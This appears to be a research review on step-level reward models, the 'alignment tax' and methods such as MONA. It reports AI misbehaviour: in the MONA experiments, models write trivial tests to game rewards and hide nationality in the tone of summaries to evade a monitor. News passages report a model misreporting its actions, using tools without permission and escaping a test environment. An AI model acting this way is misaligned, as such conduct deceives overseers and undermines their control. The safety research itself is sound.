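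These studies used different tasks from Liu and colleagues, so they don't test whether human failures still predict where newer models fail. Their results may also have causes that have little to do with people. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts two explanations for such a fall, one based on errors that accumulate with every step and the other on limits to how much earlier text a model can attend to. Neither explanation requires a preference for simple rules. Length is also a poor measure of the harm reasoning does, since difficult problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more mistakes.

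These experiments show that written reasoning can interfere with a task, which makes it risky to reward more of it on that task. But none of them changed a step reward, and such a reward could also teach a model to reason in a way that suits the task.

### Shared mechanisms and similar results

Four limits on self-explanation have a plausible counterpart in training.

| Limit in people | Nearest counterpart in models | Where the likeness lies |
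|---|---|---|
| Explaining can hurt when rules have exceptions | A chain of thought that follows an imperfect rule | Partly in the mechanism |
| Explaining a wrong answer as if it were right can entrench it | A step checker that accepts wrong steps | Mainly in the result |
| A prompt draws effort away from other work | A step reward that favors one kind of step | Mainly in the result |
| Explaining takes time that could go to practice | Step labels and extra computation cost money | In how to make a fair comparison |

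The parallel is strongest for rules with exceptions, because people and models made the same kind of mistake on nearly the same task. However, the evidence for models comes from prompting. Most research on step rewards uses mathematics, where a valid rule has no arbitrary exceptions, so it may overstate how well step rewards would work elsewhere.

Children who defended their own theories paid less attention to evidence against those theories. A step reward can reinforce an error without any such change in how a model treats evidence, because if a PRM gives a false step a high score, the update can directly make that step more probable. The models that found reasons for an answer option came closer to the human mistake, but they did so while answering questions, and their reasons were not rewarded.

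**Effort.** The students prompted about tax-law principles neglected calculation, much as the video-editing agent kept inspecting footage instead of finishing. Both had limited time or turns, so the similarity may be partly real. But the students were responding to a question, whereas the agent learned from repeated rewards. Padding under a summed PRM reward resembles the human case even less, because a model can add empty steps even when it has plenty of room to solve the problem.

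Studies of human learners and studies of step rewards are fair only if the comparison group gets the same amount of time or computation. But a learner spends extra time on every explanation, while a developer can reuse a PRM for many training runs.

### Predictions that would test the comparison

If the difficulty with exceptions carries over to training, a reward for stating a general rule should help when the rule always holds and slow learning when it has exceptions. Researchers could test this with the vehicle task by training one model on answers alone, a second with an added reward for stating a rule, and a third with an added reward for checking the license plate. If only the second model learns more slowly than the first, the harm comes from which step is rewarded rather than from rewarding steps in general.

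To test the role of grading, researchers could train three models with the same outcome reward. One would answer directly, another would reason without a grade, and the third would reason with a grade for each step. If models benefit from reasoning the way people seem to benefit from self-explanation, most of the improvement should appear between the first two. A large additional gain in the third would suggest that grading has a benefit most self-explanation studies don't measure.

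If a reward for explaining principles makes a model worse at calculation, varying the limit on response length could show whether the cause is a lack of room or reward hacking. If the model lacks room to both explain and calculate, much as students may lack time, its calculation should improve when it can write more. If it has learned to collect reward by adding explanations, its calculation should stay the same or get worse with a higher limit.

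The research on wrong answers suggests that models should learn more from a false step if the training data label it as false and explain why. Prior knowledge mattered in some of the human experiments, so a model that already solves many of the problems should gain more from such data than one that solves few.

The reverse test, with people, would also be useful. Participants could justify hundreds of judgments to an automatic grader that overrates long or confident explanations, see their score each time and earn money for it. If their justifications grow longer or more confident while their judgments fail to improve, repeated grading affects people much as it affects models. If they keep reasoning carefully, a good result from one laboratory interview is weak evidence about a PRM that scores every step of a long training run.

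## Whether sound reasoning can come at a negative alignment tax

The negative alignment tax reported in 2023 mattered because of what it might lead developers to do. Lightman and colleagues, and OpenAI in its announcement of their work, made an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers are under pressure to release the most capable model, so they may not adopt a safety method that costs performance.
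2. Rewarding each step is safer than rewarding only the answer.
3. Rewarding each step also gives better performance.
4. Developers are therefore more likely to adopt it.

The argument works only if the safer method also performs better. Researchers have since rewarded reasoning steps in many ways, and the ways that raise accuracy may not make a model safer.

### Where the argument came from

The worry that alignment lowers performance is older than the work on step rewards. In 2021, Askell and colleagues described a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones. They headed their results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because the effect could go either way. The prompt that helped their two largest models write code slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This loss hardly depended on the model's size. Changing the format of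 the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did, so a tax this small is easy to confuse with the effects of other choices. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger alignment methods might still lower performance.

Lightman and colleagues cite *Supervise process, not outcomes*, an essay by the research organization Ought (2022), for the claim that supervising steps is inherently safer. One of the essay's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted to build AI systems the same way, by dividing a long task into small ones that people understand and training each component to do its own part well.

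Ought expected process-based systems to work on tasks with little or no outcome data, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, and to have no outcome measure to game. The first benefit could produce a negative alignment tax in a different way, because a method that needs outcomes can hardly compete where there are none. This advantage doesn't extend to mathematics problems with known answers, since those answers provide the outcomes such a method needs.

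However, Ought did not expect process supervision to win easily. It called outcome-based optimization an "attractor", meaning that systems tend to drift toward it. A developer might start with components that each have a clear role, then adjust them all to improve one overall score. The score would almost always rise, but the components would lose their distinct roles. Ought noted that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones. It hoped that impressive results from process-based feedback would change researchers' habits.

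The 2023 experiment produced a result of that kind, but it tested a different sort of system. Ought's case for safety rested partly on limiting how much computation happens where people can't follow it. Lightman and colleagues graded the text that one large network wrote, and the grades did not limit or explain the computation behind each line.

### How the sign of the tax depends on the account

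Suppose a developer can train a model with answer rewards alone or add step rewards. All the figures in this example are invented.

With answer rewards alone, development costs 1 million dollars and the model gets 70% of problems right. Step rewards add 500,000 dollars, of which 300,000 pays for labels and 200,000 for running a PRM during training, and raise accuracy to 73%. Either model uses 10 cents of computation per problem. If $D$ is the development cost, $u$ the computation cost per problem, $a$ the accuracy and $n$ the number of problems the model attempts, the cost of each right answer is

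$$\frac{D + un}{an}.$$

| What the developer counts | Answer rewards | Step rewards | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 73% | −3 points |
| Accuracy with equal development budgets | 74% | 73% | +1 point |
| Cost per right answer, 10 million problems | 28.6 cents | 34.2 cents | +20% |
| Cost per right answer, 1 billion problems | 14.4 cents | 13.9 cents | −4% |
| The same, if step rewards make solutions 5% longer | 14.4 cents | 14.6 cents | +1% |
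| The same, counting only soundly reasoned answers | 16.0 cents | 15.2 cents | −5% |

The second row assumes that the developer could instead spend the extra $500,000 on more training with answer rewards and reach 74%. The last row keeps the longer solutions and assumes that 10% of the first model's right answers and 4% of the second's come from bad reasoning.

The 2023 comparison, which corresponds to the first row, measured accuracy with the same number of sampled solutions and left out the price of the labels. A full account would also include the labels not used for training. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels but trained on only about 800,000. They excluded labels used for quality control and those from tasks the labellers could not complete.

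In the invented example with solutions of equal length, step rewards start to save money after about 107 million problems. If labels cost a hundredth as much, that point falls to about 37 million. The tax could therefore be negative for a large company and positive for a small one, even if both use the same method and get the same accuracy.

### Whether the rewards that raise accuracy also make a model safer

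Lightman and colleagues considered step supervision safer for two main reasons. It encourages reasoning that people have endorsed, so people are more likely to be able to interpret it. It also rewards the reasoning directly, whereas an outcome is only a proxy for good behavior that a model may learn to exploit.

Both reasons depend on where the step labels come from. In PRM800K, people judged the steps. Progress rewards are calculated from known answers, so a step can earn a reward even if no one has endorsed it. Developers may have good reason to use these rewards, but a gain in accuracy counts as a negative alignment tax only if the model also becomes safer.

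Studies that measured the reasoning itself found mixed results. Exact step checks made reasoning sounder in artificial word problems, but stronger models lost accuracy when Ren and colleagues told them not to take shortcuts. Readability is separate from soundness, since a formal proof can be completely sound and still be hard for a person to follow. Rewarding readability can also lower performance, as DeepSeek found with its reward for keeping to one language.

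Rewarding valid steps also differs from penalizing unwelcome thoughts, such as a written plan to cheat on a test. The reward depends on whether a step follows from earlier ones, while the penalty depends on what the model reveals about its intentions. Penalizing such thoughts can teach a model to stop writing them down without changing what it does.

### Byrnes's case for a very high tax

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that step supervision might have a zero or even negative alignment tax for the systems of 2023, but expects the tax to become extremely high. He examines a proposal by Holden Karnofsky in which the AI thinks without access to the internet or to people, then suggests a step, such as sending an email. Auditors examine a small share of these suggestions before anyone carries them out. Training uses only the auditors'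 judgment of the step, never its consequences.

Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's proposal would solve one problem with outcome training. An AI trained on outcomes might gain money or influence in a way its developers would not want, do better at its task as a result, and receive a reward because nobody noticed. Repeated rewards could make the AI bolder and better at hiding this behavior. The proposal prevents this because the AI gets no credit for what its actions achieve, but Byrnes thinks an AI could still develop harmful long-term goals in some other way.

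He estimates that the tax for very capable systems is "potentially infinite", meaning that these systems might be unable to accomplish anything significant. He gives three main reasons.

An auditor may lack the context to judge an AI's suggestions. Suppose an AI designing an airplane suggests asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor would need to understand the whole project to pick it out from thousands of similar suggestions. A sufficiently thorough audit might repeat much of the project.

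An AI might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules. The auditor can't tell whether the AI already knows the rule, so training favors requests that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones that would resolve the AI's uncertainty.

Some actions are good for reasons that no auditor understands. The Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. An auditor who judged the move in advance would probably have rejected it.

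Byrnes assumes a future AI that learns mainly by reinforcement and plans with an internal model of the world. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models and that his objections may have good answers. Mathematics is only a weak test of his objections, because a checker has access to the whole problem and everything the model has written.

Long tasks are a better test. The video-editing agent kept inspecting footage instead of finishing. This illustrates Byrnes's point about information, since a search can look useful even when the agent doesn't need it. Zhao and colleagues responded by phasing out the step reward, but that left the agent learning from outcomes, which Karnofsky's proposal rules out.

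Byrnes expects the tax to grow as AI improves, whereas Askell and colleagues found that the coding tax disappeared in larger models. Both can be right because the taxes have different causes. The coding tax seems to have arisen because the prompt confused small models, and more capable models are harder to confuse. Byrnes's tax arises from what the auditor fails to understand, which grows as models become more capable unless the auditor improves too.

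### MONA and the choice to accept a cost

A Google DeepMind team turned a very similar idea into a training method called *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. For action $i$ out of $T$, the two methods give

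$$G_i^{\text{ordinary}} = r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T, \qquad G_i^{\text{MONA}} = r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}.$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is the approval of an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be without seeing its consequences. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers sensible.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the test score, so it favors trivial tests, with a total of 1.9, over thorough ones, with 1.5. MONA credits both with only the test score of 0.9, so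 the model has no reason to make the tests easier.

Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the reward used in training, but MONA produced code that did better on high-quality tests the model had not seen. MONA's alignment tax was therefore positive when measured by that reward and negative when measured by code quality.

A second experiment involved decisions on invented loan applications. The model first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality.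 With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. MONA's alignment tax was therefore positive here, because the model could have matched the accuracy of ordinary training only by discriminating.

A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both models quickly learned to avoid the penalty. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. The team suspects that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

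The comparison challenges the premise that step rewards are inherently safer, because ordinary training and MONA used the same step rewards. They differed in whether an early step could earn credit from later results. Another version of the loan experiment tested this more directly by keeping MONA's short-sighted training but replacing the overseer's approval with the result that a fixed model got when it finished the task. The hacking returned, as the model in training learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of the summary.

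*Math-Shepherd* and the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues also score a step by having another model finish the solution from there. Farquhar and colleagues exclude this kind of label from MONA and cite *Math-Shepherd* as an example. The danger is probably smaller in mathematics, where the answer key is correct and no forbidden information predicts it. But the steps such a system rewards are only as trustworthy as the outcome measure used to score them.

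MONA can't stop a hack that takes a single step, such as code that lists the expected outputs, and it would not easily discover a strategy like AlphaGo's 37th move. In a simple grid game, when approval was less accurate, the model needed to plan further ahead to perform well, and planning further ahead made hacking more likely. The size of the alignment tax therefore depends partly on how good the overseer is.

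Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the possible loss of performance. They proposed it for more capable systems, where developers might accept lower measured performance in exchange for safety properties that they can't measure directly. If the safer method also performed better, as was argued in 2023, developers would not face this trade-off.

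### What developers did

The argument that a negative tax would lead to adoption does not match how published methods developed. DeepSeek rejected PRMs for DeepSeek-R1, partly because of reward hacking, which the 2023 comparison did not test. DeepSeek later returned to grading reasoning for proofs, which fits Ought's argument about tasks without outcome data better than it fits the adoption argument. Companies disclose too little about their newest models to show how widely they use step rewards.

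The premise that developers resist costly safety measures also needs qualifying. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. It did worse than its predecessor in two areas of safety: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task or used outside tools without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

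OpenAI accepted other tradeoffs for safety that year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In the invented account, a 20% rise in the computation for each problem would far outweigh a three-point gain in accuracy.

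These decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept a positive alignment tax, but the circumstances made this easier. OpenAI acted after public incidents, and an agent that misreports its actions is also a worse product. Customers already had a recent model, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026).

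Holding back a finished model also differs from choosing a training method with an alignment tax. OpenAI had test results showing specific failures in GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer choosing between rewards at the start of training knows much less about which failures a safer reward would prevent, so the tax is probably harder to justify.

If common rules required every leading developer to make similar sacrifices for safety, a safer training method would no longer have to outperform the alternatives to be worth adopting. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has also promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to managing risk, "even if that means slowing the advancement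 of model capabilities".
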